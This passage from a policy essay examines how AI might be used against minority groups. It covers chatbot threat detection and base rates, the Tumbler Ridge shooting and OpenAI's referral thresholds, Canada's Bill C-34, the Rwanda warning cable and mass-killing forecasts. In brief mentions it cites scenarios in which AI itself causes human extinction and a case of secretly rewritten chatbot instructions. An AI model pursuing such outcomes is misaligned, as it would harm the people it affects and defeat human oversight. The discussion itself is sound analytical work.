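Whether exclusion is deliberate depends on what the people in charge know and want. A company that discovers the bias and corrects it has made a mistake. One that has reliable evidence of the harm and a practical remedy but leaves the system unchanged is harder to excuse, though it may care more about money than about the group. Exclusion is deliberate when someone chooses to use the system because it shuts the group out. Internal messages are the best evidence of that intent, as they were against Wohl and Burkman. Without them, investigators may have to rely on signs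 such as concealment or a rule with no business purpose.

Speech can be hostile to a group's interests and still be lawful. Someone may campaign for less immigration or criticise a religion, even if members of a minority feel less welcome as a result. Under the Rabat Plan of Action, a UN-backed guide, whether speech counts as incitement depends on the political context, the speaker's standing and intent, the content and reach of the words, and the likelihood of harm. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) used the plan, among other standards, to assess 232 Facebook posts found during a year of monitoring. A language model could write that many posts in minutes, so reviewers who judge each post carefully will not keep up with an automated campaign.

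### The free-expression objection

Defenders of free speech argue that restrictions on speech rest on an exaggerated view of its effects. Danning makes this case about the Rwandan radio station RTLM in *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence*, published by FIRE, the American free-speech organisation he worked for. He argues that when RTLM told killers where to find victims, it was helping to commit murder, and American law would almost certainly not protect those broadcasts. He sees much less support for the claim that the station's abuse made ordinary people hate and kill their neighbours, though people often cite Rwanda to justify wider limits on hate speech.

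The limits could also do harm if the wrong people enforce them. Myanmar's authorities arrested and harassed journalists and human rights defenders while fostering hatred of the Rohingya. If they had received broader powers over speech, they would probably have used them against the people reporting the abuses.

One reply is that violence is not the only harm that matters. Amnesty International argues that anti-Rohingya content on Facebook directly damaged rights to equality and non-discrimination, apart from any attacks that followed. This argument is reasonable, but without a high threshold it could justify very broad restrictions. In its recommendations, reprinted in Sri Lanka Brief's *OHCHR Myanmar report*, the UN mission asked platforms to base moderation on international human rights law and to respect users' freedom of expression and privacy.

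Much of the conduct described here can be restricted without banning an opinion. Courts can punish a false threat about a voter's personal data, and a company can stop an employee from secretly rewriting a chatbot's instructions. A platform can also limit how many accounts one person operates, whatever his views. These measures don't settle what to do about an AI system that openly and lawfully argues against a minority's interests, perhaps more persuasively than any human opponent. Requiring such a system to identify itself as AI would respect free speech but may not make it much less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not reduce their persuasive effect.

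## Can a dangerous user be picked out before an attack?

An AI company can report a user who is planning violence only if it can tell that person apart from everyone else who asks about violence. Often nobody else could notice the plan. But people planning mass violence are so rare among a popular chatbot's users that even a very accurate detector would mostly flag harmless people.

### The base-rate problem

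A base rate is how common something is in a population before we look at any particular evidence. Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users, and the base rate of planning mass violence among them is one in ten million, or 120 people. If an automated detector catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, it finds about 119 of the 120 but also flags 1.2 million harmless people. These false positives outnumber the true alarms by about 10,000 to one.

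The company could then send every alarm to a second review. Suppose the reviewers keep 95% of the true alarms and 0.1% of the false ones. If their mistakes are independent of the detector's, about 113 true alarms and 1,200 false ones remain.

| Stage | Planning violence | Harmless | Share planning violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 120 | 1.2 billion | 1 in 10 million |
| After the detector | 119 | 1.2 million | 1 in 10,000 |
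| After an independent review | 113 | 1,200 | 1 in 12 |
| After a review that repeats some of the detector's mistakes | 113 | 60,000 | 1 in 530 |

The general rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (share of dangerous people flagged ÷ share of harmless people flagged)

The detector multiplies the odds that a flagged person is dangerous by 990 (99% divided by 0.1%), and the independent review multiplies them by another 950. Together they raise the odds by a factor of almost a million, but the odds started at one in ten million, so a person flagged by both is still probably not dangerous.

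All these figures are invented, but the number of users is plausible. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government of "hundreds of millions" of users. Nobody knows how many users are planning mass violence. If one in a million were, the two stages would leave about 1,130 true alarms and 1,200 false ones, so nearly half the remaining suspects would be dangerous. If one in 100 million were, fewer than 1% of the remaining suspects would be dangerous. The accuracy figures are probably too optimistic. A company seldom learns which of the people it flagged would have gone on to attack, so it has little data for measuring its detector's accuracy.

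The most doubtful assumption is that the reviewers' errors are independent of the software's. Both judgements are based on the same text. If a thriller writer's massacre scene is detailed and believable enough for the software to flag, it will alarm the reviewers for the same reason. In the table's last row, reviewers let through 5% of the false alarms instead of 0.1%, which leaves 60,000 harmless people under suspicion. A review would be more independent if it drew on other evidence, such as whether the person had threatened a relative or recently bought a gun. A chatbot company doesn't have that information, and collecting it on 1.2 million people would be a serious intrusion.

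Reading 1.2 million flagged accounts at ten minutes each would take 200,000 hours. If that many were flagged every week, the company would need 5,000 full-time reviewers, and even the independent review would wrongly pick out more than 60,000 people a year.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on anonymous sources, that the user had described scenes of gun violence and that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police. Lawsuits against OpenAI allege that several of them recommended calling and that the company's leaders decided against it. OpenAI banned the account and told nobody outside the company. According to O'Leary, OpenAI made no referral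 because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which its rules then required.

The user opened a second account, and OpenAI's system for spotting banned users who return missed it. CityNews' *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026) repeats a magazine report, based on undisclosed sources, that the user later presented violent requests as fiction.

On 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed her mother and a sibling at home. She then killed six people at the local secondary school, five of them children, before killing herself. There is no public evidence that she chose her victims as members of a target group, but the case is relevant because a company had noticed her eight months earlier.

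Global News' *Federal government raises concerns over OpenAI safety measures after B.C. tragedy* (2026) reports that two days after the killings, OpenAI asked the provincial government for a contact at the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the federal force. OpenAI discovered the second account only when the attacker's name became public, and passed it to the police.

In her letter of 26 February, O'Leary described looser rules for referral. Mental health and behavioural experts now help to assess difficult cases, and OpenAI can refer a user who has not discussed a target, a method or a time. She wrote that under these rules the company would report the June 2025 account if it were found today. She also promised a direct contact with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who come back.

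Work on the new criteria had begun "several months" before the letter, so apparently before the killings. O'Leary does not mention anyone rechecking accounts that OpenAI had banned under the old rules. Such a check would have covered far fewer people than a search of all users, and might have caught this account in time.

Canada's culture minister, Marc Miller, called OpenAI's decision "an egregious human error", according to CNA's *Canada's move to rein in AI chatbots*. That fits if leaders overruled staff who had correctly judged the danger. But if staff applied a rule that required signs of an imminent attack, other careful reviewers might have made the same decision. In either case, the software worked as intended and the failure came afterwards.

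It is harder to say whether a referral would have prevented the attack. Police had already visited the family home several times over mental health concerns. The attacker had also made a simulation of a shopping-mall massacre on the gaming platform Roblox. The police, OpenAI and Roblox therefore each had different information about the attacker. Together, that information looks alarming, at least in hindsight, and better sharing between companies might have connected some of it.

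Outsiders also cannot judge how clear the warning was. British Columbia's attorney general made this complaint when the province sued OpenAI in California, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026). The RCMP says every company it asked for information has complied, but its investigation is still open. A coroner's inquest is still to come, according to Western Standard's *BC NDP government retains counsel to pursue legal action against OpenAI*.

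This account is famous because its owner killed people. We most need to know how many similar accounts OpenAI banned that month, and even the full conversations would not show that. Reporting them all seems an easy choice if there were ten, but if there were 50,000, whoever received the reports might have missed the one that mattered.

### Why the conversations are ambiguous

Many useful questions are dual use. A caterer, a paramedic and an attacker might all ask how many people attend a religious festival and when the crowd is largest. The former Boko Haram members who described using chatbots recalled requests that would have looked just as innocent. A detector strict enough to flag the attacker's question will also flag the same question from the caterer and the paramedic.

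A plan may also be spread over many conversations. Varga describes a 16-year-old in Pirkkala, Finland, who used ChatGPT during six months of preparation before stabbing three classmates. He wants companies to look for changes over time, such as a growing fixation, a narrowing grievance or language that rehearses an attack. This might reveal a pattern that no single message contains. But a company would have to keep and connect months of private conversations, and novelists and doctoral students also become more absorbed in one subject over time. Varga chose his cases because they ended in violence, and his firm has developed a monitoring system of this kind, so his proposal also needs testing on ordinary users.

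If someone uses several services, each company sees only part of their activity. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home may leave no conversation for any company to see. A ban can make this worse, because the company loses sight of the user without stopping whatever they were planning. In Tumbler Ridge, the banned user came back with a new account and OpenAI did not recognise her.

Fiction and research also make dangerous users harder to pick out. Most people who write about murder are writing stories, so a request for a violent scene is weak evidence that someone is planning an attack. A company that treated all such requests as suspicious would flag huge numbers of crime writers, game designers and history students, but if it ignored all violence in fiction, it would miss anyone using a story as cover.

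An attacker with a target group is hard to pick out by his repeated questions about it, because historians of that group, journalists who cover hate crime and members of the group ask about it repeatedly too. A volunteer who looks after security at a synagogue, for example, has good reason to ask about past attacks on synagogues. A careless detector could therefore put members of a threatened group under more suspicion than their neighbours.

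### What attackers reveal to other people

Police, psychologists and schools use threat assessment to judge whether a worrying person is moving towards violence. Researchers in the field have found many cases of "leakage", in which an attacker discloses his intentions to a third party.

*The Final Report and Findings of the Safe School Initiative* (Vossekuil et al., 2002) examined 37 attacks on American schools for the US Secret Service and Department of Education. In 81% of them, at least one other person, usually a friend or schoolmate, had known that the attacker was thinking about or planning the attack. Only 17% of the attackers had directly threatened their targets, so someone who waited for a direct threat would have missed most of them.

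Adults disclose their plans less often. Silver, Simons and Craun (2018) studied 63 active shooters for the FBI in *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* and found leakage in 56% of cases. Seven of the eight shooters under 18 had revealed their intent, compared with about half of the adults. The rate seems to be similar or higher among lone-actor terrorists. Gill, Horgan and Deckert (2014) studied 119 of them in *Bombing Alone* and found that in 64% of cases the person had told family or friends what he intended to do.

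These studies start with known attackers, so they measure how many attackers talked, whereas a company needs to know how many of the people who talk will attack. Cornell and colleagues (2004), in *Guidelines for Student Threat Assessment*, came closer to that question by following 188 threats made by pupils in 35 Virginia schools. The schools quickly resolved about 70% of them as jokes, outbursts or other passing remarks. When the researchers later interviewed the principals, none knew of a threat that a pupil had carried out. The sample is far too small to measure something as rare as a school shooting, but it shows how misleading it would be to treat the 81% figure as the chance that someone who makes a threat will attack.

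The data in all these studies also predate modern chatbots. Some attackers do confide in software. The man who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021 had exchanged about 5,000 messages with a companion chatbot, and had told it that he meant to kill the Queen. There are too few known cases like his to estimate how often attackers do this. People might tell a chatbot more than they would tell a friend, because a friend might be horrified, or they might tell it less once they learn that companies report users to the police.

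When a man says something alarming to a friend, she has other advantages over a company. She may know whether he owns a gun or has just lost his job, and she can ask him what he meant. Threat assessors similarly interview the person and those around him, and return to the case later. The second review in the calculation needs this kind of independent evidence. A trained team might be able to gather it for 1,300 people, but not for 1.2 million.

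People also often fail to act on what they hear. Someone reported the shooter's worrying behaviour to the police in only 41% of the FBI's cases. That figure covers all worrying behaviour, not only statements of intent, but it suggests that better reporting by families and schools could help without anyone reading private chats.

### When should a company tell the police?

A referral threshold is the level of evidence at which a company reports a user to the police. With a lower threshold, companies report more people who are planning violence, but also more who are not. Existing and proposed rules differ in the evidence they require and in whether reporting is compulsory.

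| Rule | Evidence | Must the company report? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2025 | Credible and imminent planning | Only under its own policy |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Potential risk of imminent violence, even with no stated target, method or time | Only under its own policy |
| US Stored Communications Act | Good-faith belief in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury | No, but it may |
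| Canadian privacy law | Belief in a risk of significant harm or a future breach of law | No, but it may |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 18 | Suspicion of a crime threatening life or safety | Yes, if it hosts users' content |
| Canada's Bill C-34, as introduced | Reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person | No, but a regulator would issue guidelines |

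Imminence is a poor test for mass killing, though it is a sensible one for sending an ambulance. An ambitious plan is likely to take months and is probably easiest to interrupt early on. A user who is still choosing a method would not meet OpenAI's old test because his attack is not imminent, even though there is plenty of time to stop him.

Van Dort explains in *Closing the Reporting Gap* that OpenAI's failure to report broke no Canadian law and would have broken no American one. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, concluded that companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds", especially when missing them has no consequences. Osman (2026) reports in *OpenAI pledges stronger safety protocols* that Eby wants national standards.

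Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act already requires hosting services of any size to tell the authorities when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, though Van Dort describes the duty as applying to large platforms. It is less clear whether a private conversation with a chatbot counts as hosted content.

Van Dort proposes that the United States model the reporting of threats on its law on child abuse material. American providers that learn of such material must report it to a national tipline, which passes it to the police, and they face heavy fines if they don't. They have no duty to search for it. Under her proposal, companies would send threats flagged by their software to a tipline, and experts would decide which ones the police should see.

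This would take a difficult judgement away from companies that have their own reputations to protect. But an abuse image is usually illegal whatever its owner intends, whereas a violent message may be a threat, a joke or part of a novel. If companies forwarded everything their software flagged, the tipline would receive the 1.2 million false positives. Either the companies would still have to screen most of them out, or the tipline would need an enormous staff.

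### Canada's Bill C-34

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34 (Parliament of Canada, *Safe Social Media Act*, 2026) on 10 June 2026. Under the bill, a new Digital Safety Commission would regulate social media and chatbots. The commission would have to issue guidelines on when a company should notify the RCMP that a user may kill or seriously injure someone, and on what information to hand over.

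The bill as introduced does not include a duty to report. Chatbot companies would have to publish the criteria they use for notifying the police, "if any", which implies that a company could lawfully have none. They would also have to tell the commission how often they had notified the police, which force and in what circumstances, though they would leave the circumstances out of the published version. The bill would not require them to search conversations for harmful content.

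Companies would have a firmer duty towards the user. If someone expressed an intention to commit suicide or seriously harm another person, the chatbot would have to break off at once and direct them to a crisis service where they could reach a person. A company that breached its duties under the bill could face penalties of up to C$10 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and more for offences, according to Mondaq's *Bill C-34 At A Glance*. Ignoring a guideline would presumably not be a breach in itself.

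The bill would probably cover the best-known chatbots. The law firm Osler's *When Does An AI Chatbot Assistant Become A Regulated Chatbot?* finds that ChatGPT and Claude satisfy four of the five parts of the bill's definition. The remaining part, which is vague but broad, requires that people could use the system to simulate a lasting human-like relationship. The definition covers only systems that communicate over the internet, so it would exclude a model running on someone's own computer.

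As of early December 2026, C-34 was not law. The House of Commons heritage committee was holding hearings, and Miller, who appeared before it on 1 December, said he was open to "reasonable" amendments, according to Global News' *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says*. Once the committee finishes its work, the bill must still pass its remaining stages in the House and Senate, according to CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026). When the government introduced the bill, officials thought it could take a year to pass and that setting up the regulator would take another 18 months. On that timetable, the guidelines would not arrive until about the end of 2028.

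Much of the bill's content is also undecided. The law professor Michael Geist told the committee that he supports a legal duty on platforms to act responsibly, but he counted 50 key decisions that the bill leaves to cabinet or the commission (remarks printed in *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, Geist 2026). An especially important one is the threshold for telling the police. "Reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk is a much lower standard than the credible and imminent planning that OpenAI's old rule required, so guidelines that recommended a report whenever the lower standard was met could produce far more referrals.

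### Privacy and people who need help

After a false referral, the police learn what someone wrote in private, and officers may come to the door. Van Dort reports that OpenAI has raised this risk, and notes that a startled person may react badly and the visit may end in serious harm. Department of Justice Canada's own review, *Bill C-34* (2026), lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill engages.

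The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* goes further and warns that the crisis rule could expose conversations to police review. The rule would direct the user to a crisis service without sending the conversation anywhere. The worry about incentives is better founded, because a company that fails to report a killer may face lawsuits and public anger, as OpenAI has, while one that reports a harmless person will usually face no consequences. That imbalance would encourage companies to report too much, even without a legal duty to report.

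People looking for help may be the most exposed. Vincent Paquin, a psychiatrist at McGill University, is concerned that more and more people use chatbots for mental health support, according to Global News' *OpenAI's handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions*. Some of them will describe violent thoughts. For example, unwanted images of hurting a family member are a well-known symptom of obsessive-compulsive disorder, and people who have them are typically horrified by them. If they expect a visit from the police, they may tell nobody.

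A rule that discouraged people from revealing violent plans could be dangerous as well as cruel, because it would remove one of the few chances to intervene. Peterson and colleagues (2021) studied 170 perpetrators of mass public shootings in the United States and found that nearly half had revealed their plans. Those who did were more likely to have been suicidal or in counselling, and the researchers suggested that the disclosure was often a cry for help.

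There is some evidence from therapy that a duty to report threats can increase violence. In the Tarasoff case of 1976, California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. Many states adopted similar rules. The economist Griffin Edwards compared states over time in *Doing Their Duty* (2014) and estimated that a mandatory duty to warn increased homicides by about 5%. Patients may have stopped confiding, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. This is one statistical study that did not observe therapy sessions, and chatbot users may behave differently. Still, lawmakers should not assume that more reporting always reduces violence.

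Supporters of reporting can answer some of these objections. Doctors and therapists work under limits to confidentiality, and most patients still talk to them. OpenAI and other companies already scan conversations, so a public rule might protect users better than a private one that staff can interpret as strictly or loosely as they like. Varga argues for defined thresholds, written criteria and decisions that auditors can check afterwards. A company can also respond in stages, offering a crisis line to many people, having trained staff review fewer, and calling the police about very few.

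These safeguards would be more convincing if anyone published the outcomes of referrals. Bill C-34 would require companies to count their notifications to the police, but not to find out what the police discovered. Outcomes would still be an imperfect measure, because if a person the police visited never attacks anyone, the police may have prevented a murder or frightened a harmless person, such as someone writing a novel. But if the police recorded whether they found a weapon, a plan or another serious sign of danger, a regulator could at least estimate whether one in 12 referrals was justified or one in 500.

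## Why do governments and publics recognise threats to a group so late?

A warning can fail in three ways. The people who could stop an attack may never receive it, may receive it but not believe it, or may believe it and still do nothing. Better intelligence can help a government that doesn't know about a threat, but not one that knows what is coming and has decided not to intervene.

The economist Thomas Schelling made a similar point in his foreword to a book on the 1941 Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, excerpted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018). He says a government's surprise includes dangers that everyone assumes somebody else is handling, decisions delayed by internal disagreement, and people's inability to act until they are sure the moment has come, "which is usually too late". These failures can happen even when a government has plenty of information.

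### Signals and noise

*Pearl Harbor* (Wohlstetter, 1962) examines why the United States was so unprepared for the attack. American intelligence could read top-secret Japanese codes, and Washington could usually predict Japan's diplomatic moves. According to RAND's *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019), her answer was that the Americans did not see the signals amid the noise. A signal is evidence of the danger that is really coming, and noise is everything that arrives with it, including evidence of dangers that never materialise. In 1941 there were also good reasons to expect a Japanese attack on Southeast Asia or the Soviet Union.

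Suppose a mosque receives 200 hostile messages a year, and one comes from a man who has started planning an attack. After the attack, investigators will find his message and people will ask why nobody acted on it, even though it was hard to tell apart from the other 199 when it arrived.

Expectations also affect which evidence people take seriously. The CIA's *Pearl Harbor Estimating* describes an American stereotype that the Japanese were too weak to do serious harm and knew it. Someone who believed this would have discounted even a clear sign of an attack.

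Once people know how an event turned out, they overestimate how predictable the outcome was. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff gave volunteers an account of a little-known nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with several possible outcomes. He told some of them which outcome had supposedly occurred. They rated that outcome as more likely than the other volunteers did, even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as though they didn't know it.

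US senator Chris Coons, quoted by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, said that "the warning signs were abundant" before the Holocaust and the killings in Rwanda and the Balkans. That is true, but to judge how clear those signs were, we would also need to know how many other countries had similar signs and no genocide. Hindsight can therefore make us too harsh on people who missed a warning and too confident that we would recognise the next one.

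### The warning from Kigali

In January 1994 Roméo Dallaire, a Canadian general, commanded the UN peacekeepers in Rwanda. They were monitoring a peace agreement between the Hutu-dominated government and the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a Tutsi-led rebel army. On 10 January his officers met an informant who said he trained the Interahamwe, the ruling party's militia. That night Dallaire sent UN headquarters in New York a cable about what the informant had said.

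According to a later United Nations inquiry, the informant claimed that the militia had 1,700 trained men in groups of 40 around Kigali, the capital. He said he had orders to register every Tutsi in the city and suspected that this was for their extermination. He said his men could kill up to 1,000 people in 20 minutes, and that the militia also planned to kill Belgian peacekeepers so that Belgium would withdraw its troops. He offered to reveal a store of at least 135 weapons if the UN protected his family.

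Dallaire told New York that he intended to act within 36 hours and asked for guidance only on how to protect the informant. He admitted that the informant's tip might be a trap.

The National Security Archive (2014), a research group at George Washington University, reconstructed the response from UN and court documents. UN headquarters in New York told Dallaire that same evening to do nothing until he had clear guidance. In a fuller reply the next day, it said that raiding the weapons store would exceed his mandate and that he must avoid anything that might lead to the use of force. It told him to take the matter to President Habyarimana, whose own party the militia served. It also refused to protect the informant. Dallaire reported on 12 January that the president was "very scared" by the news about the weapons, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's list of the cables.

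The informant, Jean-Pierre Turatsinze, showed a peacekeeper about 50 rifles at the party's headquarters and took the UN to three more arms stores the next evening. He said he had lists of Tutsi but would not hand them over without protection. The UN refused to protect him, and so lost its best chance of finding out whether the lists existed. He disappeared in February and later joined the RPF.

Officials had reasons to doubt Turatsinze. Dallaire's force had no unit that could assess intelligence, so it sent the reports to Belgian military intelligence in Brussels. The analyst there considered him an unreliable deserter who might want money or asylum. The French embassy found his claims plausible but could not rule out a plot to discredit the president.

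### What the inquiries concluded

In 1997 the Belgian Senate criticised Belgian military intelligence for paying too little attention to Turatsinze. The UN inquiry, led by the former Swedish prime minister Ingvar Carlsson, reported two years later. According to the United Nations' *Press Conference on Report of Rwanda Inquiry Team* (1999), Carlsson said the serious mistake was failing to follow up the cable, which should have gone to the Secretary-General and the whole Security Council. He did not blame officials for refusing the raid, because the Council had given the force a narrower mandate than the peace agreement envisaged. His colleague Han Sung-Joo thought it "difficult, if not impossible" to conclude from the cable that genocide was coming.

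The UN tribunal for Rwanda was more sceptical of the informant, Turatsinze. Its judges found that the army had armed and trained the militia, but they were not convinced that the purpose was to exterminate Tutsi rather than prepare for another war with the RPF. He had also given false information about his own training. The judges added that his predictions coming true in April did not prove that his information had been reliable in January.

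All three kinds of failure contributed. In August 1993 the UN published a report by its investigator Waly Bacre Ndiaye, who discussed whether the killing of Tutsi already amounted to genocide. The people planning the peacekeeping mission apparently did not know about it. Others had Turatsinze's warning but doubted it.

But the failure to act seems to have mattered most. UN officials briefed the United States, Belgium and France on the growing crisis. After the deaths of American soldiers in Somalia in 1993, the US government did not want to take risks in Rwanda. In April 1994, when mass killing was clearly under way, the Security Council cut the size of the force. The inquiry also criticised the continued focus on achieving a ceasefire, as though the genocide were mainly a resumption of the war (United Nations, 1999).

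Nobody knows whether Dallaire's raid would have saved many lives. The militiamen at the roadblocks killed most of their victims with machetes and other simple weapons, so losing 135 guns would not have disarmed them. But the raid might have shown the organisers that the UN was willing to obstruct them.

### Forecasting mass killing

Dallaire had to rely on one man whose story he could not check, whereas statistical forecasts use public data. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum and Dartmouth College run the Early Warning Project, which ranks countries each year by their risk of a new mass killing. Its report *Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25* (2024) defines a mass killing as armed groups deliberately killing at least 1,000 civilians in their own country within a year because the victims belong to a particular group.

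According to the Early Warning Project's *Methodology*, researchers compare countries where mass killings began with countries where none did, and then look for the same patterns in current data. They use logistic regression, which has this form:

log odds of a new mass killing = constant + (weight₁ × factor₁) + (weight₂ × factor₂) + …

The log odds convert into a percentage risk for the next two years. A computer finds the weights that best fit past cases, with a penalty that shrinks the weights and removes factors that add little. The penalty makes coincidences in the old data less likely to distort the forecast.

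The project uses more than 30 factors to help predict mass killing, including population, infant mortality, recent coup attempts, deaths in battle, religious freedom and the share of people who face discrimination. These factors need not cause mass killing. Infant mortality, for example, may help predict it because it tends to be high in countries with weak governments.

The Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing*, which covers 2025–26, ranks Myanmar, Chad and Sudan highest and India fourth. The Wire's *India Among Top Countries at Risk of Mass Atrocities* gives India's estimated risk as 7.5%, so by that estimate a new mass killing is unlikely even in a country ranked this high.

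The Early Warning Project's *Accuracy of Our Forecasting Model* tests the 2020 version of the model on past years, starting in 1994. It measures how many mass killings the model caught, because a model that never predicted one would be right about 99% of the time and still be useless. Of the 33 mass killings that began, 21 (64%) were in countries on the model's list of the 30 most at risk. Thirty countries picked at random from about 160 would have caught only 19%. Missing data explain three of the 12 misses, including Syria in 2011.

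When the researchers counted every country with a risk of 4% or more as high-risk, they caught 71% of the mass killings but had about 20 false alarms for each one. No cut-off gave more correct alarms than false ones. Goldsmith and Butcher (2017) describe the same base-rate problem in their check of another project's forecasts.

Some of these alarms were not really mistakes. Sierra Leone's estimated risk stayed above 10% from 1994 to 2003 and reached 25%, but no new mass killing began. If four countries each have a 25% risk, we should expect three of them to avoid one. Twenty false alarms are also much easier to tolerate here than when a company reports chatbot users to the police, because a false alarm here usually leads an analyst to study a country more closely.

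Better forecasts do not guarantee a better response. According to the project, warnings about the Rohingya in Myanmar, and about South Sudan and Ethiopia, did not prompt enough early action.

### Could these forecasts detect a private actor?

The Early Warning Project has counted killings by non-state groups since 2017, but every factor in its calculation describes a country. It considers only factors with reliable measures for nearly all countries over many years, which excludes anything about a particular company, movement or person. It leaves out even dangerous speech, for lack of suitable data.

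The limits of national risk scores matter least for armed movements, which tend to grow where there is already war or weak government. Iraq was an obvious country to worry about before the Islamic State's genocide of the Yazidis, though a national score could not have shown that the Yazidis of Sinjar were about to be attacked. Aum Shinrikyo is a harder case because it built its weapons programme in a rich, stable democracy, and its activities would not have changed indicators such as Japan's infant mortality rate or history of coups.

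The project's predictions might also miss an AI-assisted attack, because its definition does not cover attacks on civilians in another country or campaigns that shut out a group without killing anyone. The data also lag, since the assessment published in December 2024 described conditions at the end of 2023. A small group could form, plan and attack in less time than that.

Noticing a non-state group that might use AI against part of humanity requires evidence about the group itself, such as what its members have said, bought or tried to build. Different organisations usually hold different pieces of this evidence.

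### When everyone knows and nobody moves

Even if each organisation works out what is happening, all of them may wait, because private knowledge can be much less useful than common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

Suppose a payment company and a web host both serve a movement that plans to drive a minority out of a region. Each has discovered the plan but doesn't know whether the other has. If both cut the movement off, the plan fails and each gains 5 points. If only one does, the movement survives and sues that company, which loses 10 points. A company that waits neither gains nor loses points.

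If the payment company thinks there is a probability *p* that the host will act, its expected result from acting is:

5*p* − 10(1 − *p*)

This is positive only if *p* is above two thirds. The payment company has no idea what the host knows, so it sets *p* at one half. It then expects to lose 2.5 points by acting, so it waits. The host makes the same calculation and also waits, so the movement keeps both suppliers even though both want to stop it.

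An email from the host would help, but the host might not know whether anyone had read it. If the two companies discuss the evidence in the same room, each can be sure that the other knows. Each could still fear that the other will back out, so common knowledge makes joint action easier but does not guarantee it. Common knowledge would not have been enough in Rwanda, where the main governments had the same briefings and did not want to intervene.

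### Should people discuss catastrophes in public?

Critch and Tsimerman (2025) argue in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* that people need some common knowledge that a catastrophe is plausible before they can prevent it. Even if everyone privately finds a scenario believable, nobody may want to bring it up, because it sounds fantastical. Large institutions also need public support for some preventive measures. So Critch and Tsimerman tell short stories in which AI leads to the death of nearly everyone, whether by accident or through the intentions of states, institutions, individuals or AI itself.

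Critch and Tsimerman write about humanity as a whole, but their argument applies at least as well to a single group. A member of a minority who warns that somebody wants to eradicate it may sound hysterical until others say the same. However, Critch and Tsimerman do not show that such stories lead to action, and the Early Warning Project's experience suggests that publicity alone often doesn't.

Publicity can also give attackers ideas. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote that he and his associates had noticed the potential of biological weapons only because their enemies kept saying how easy such weapons were to make. Another group given the same idea might get further than al-Qaeda did. Public discussion can avoid much of this risk by covering who might be attacked, the warning signs and who should respond, while leaving out methods.

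Officials sometimes keep quiet for fear of causing panic. Sociologists who study disasters have generally found that mass panic is rarer than officials expect. A greater danger is that frightened people will turn on a minority they associate with the threat.

### Who is threatening whom?

People who attack a group often say they are defending themselves. According to Human Rights Watch, the Rwandan human rights organisation ARDHO reported in December 1993 that attackers were calling Tutsi civilians accomplices of the RPF and saying that their extermination would be a good thing. The RPF was an army that had invaded the country, which made the claim more persuasive. A propaganda document found in Rwanda after the genocide recommended "accusation in a mirror", or accusing your enemies of what your own side is planning.

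Others appeal to science. The Human Betterment Foundation, a private organisation founded in California in 1928, promoted the sterilisation of people it considered unfit and claimed that this benefited both them and society. A company today might appeal to efficiency, saying its software only rejects unprofitable customers, even if it rejects nearly everyone from one community.

Sometimes the stated aim is genuine. One way to check is to ask whether the actor would accept another way of achieving it that spared the group. A militia worried about rebel infiltrators does not need the name of every Tutsi child. A lender worried about bad debts should be glad to lend to a member of the minority who has always repaid on time.

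The opposite mistake is to treat a harmless group as a threat. Within months of Pearl Harbor, the US government began removing about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry, most of them American citizens, from the West Coast and confining them in camps. General John DeWitt, who recommended the removal, argued that the absence of sabotage so far was a sign that it was coming. By that reasoning, nothing Japanese Americans did could have cleared them. In 1983 a federal commission blamed the policy on "race prejudice, war hysteria and a failure of political leadership".

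### What an advance test would need

A good test would have to work before anyone knew the outcome, without giving persecutors a new pretext. The table lists six questions the test should include and shows how far the UN could have answered them in January 1994.

| Question | Why it matters | Answer in January 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| What has the actor said or done? | Ancestry and belief are not evidence of a plot | Trained a militia, hidden weapons and reportedly ordered lists of Tutsi |
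| Could it achieve its stated aim without harming the group? | Persecution may pass for defence, science or efficiency | Yes, if the lists covered all Tutsi rather than suspected rebels |
| What can it do now, and what does it lack? | Hatred alone does not kill thousands | It had men and rifles; the informant's claim about killing speed was untested |
| Do independent sources agree? | One informant may lie | Peacekeepers saw weapons, but nobody at the UN saw the lists |
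| How often does similar evidence lead to nothing? | Most alarms about rare events are false | Unknown |
| Who must respond, and by when? | Everyone may think somebody else is responsible | Nobody had a clear duty to follow up |

The amount of evidence needed should depend on the response. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* urges American leaders to make military plans that do not require a perfectly clear warning. Waiting may bring better evidence, but it also leaves less time to use it, a choice that *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* analyses from the point of view of an intelligence analyst. A simple rule is to act when:

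probability of the attack × harm the response would prevent > cost of the response

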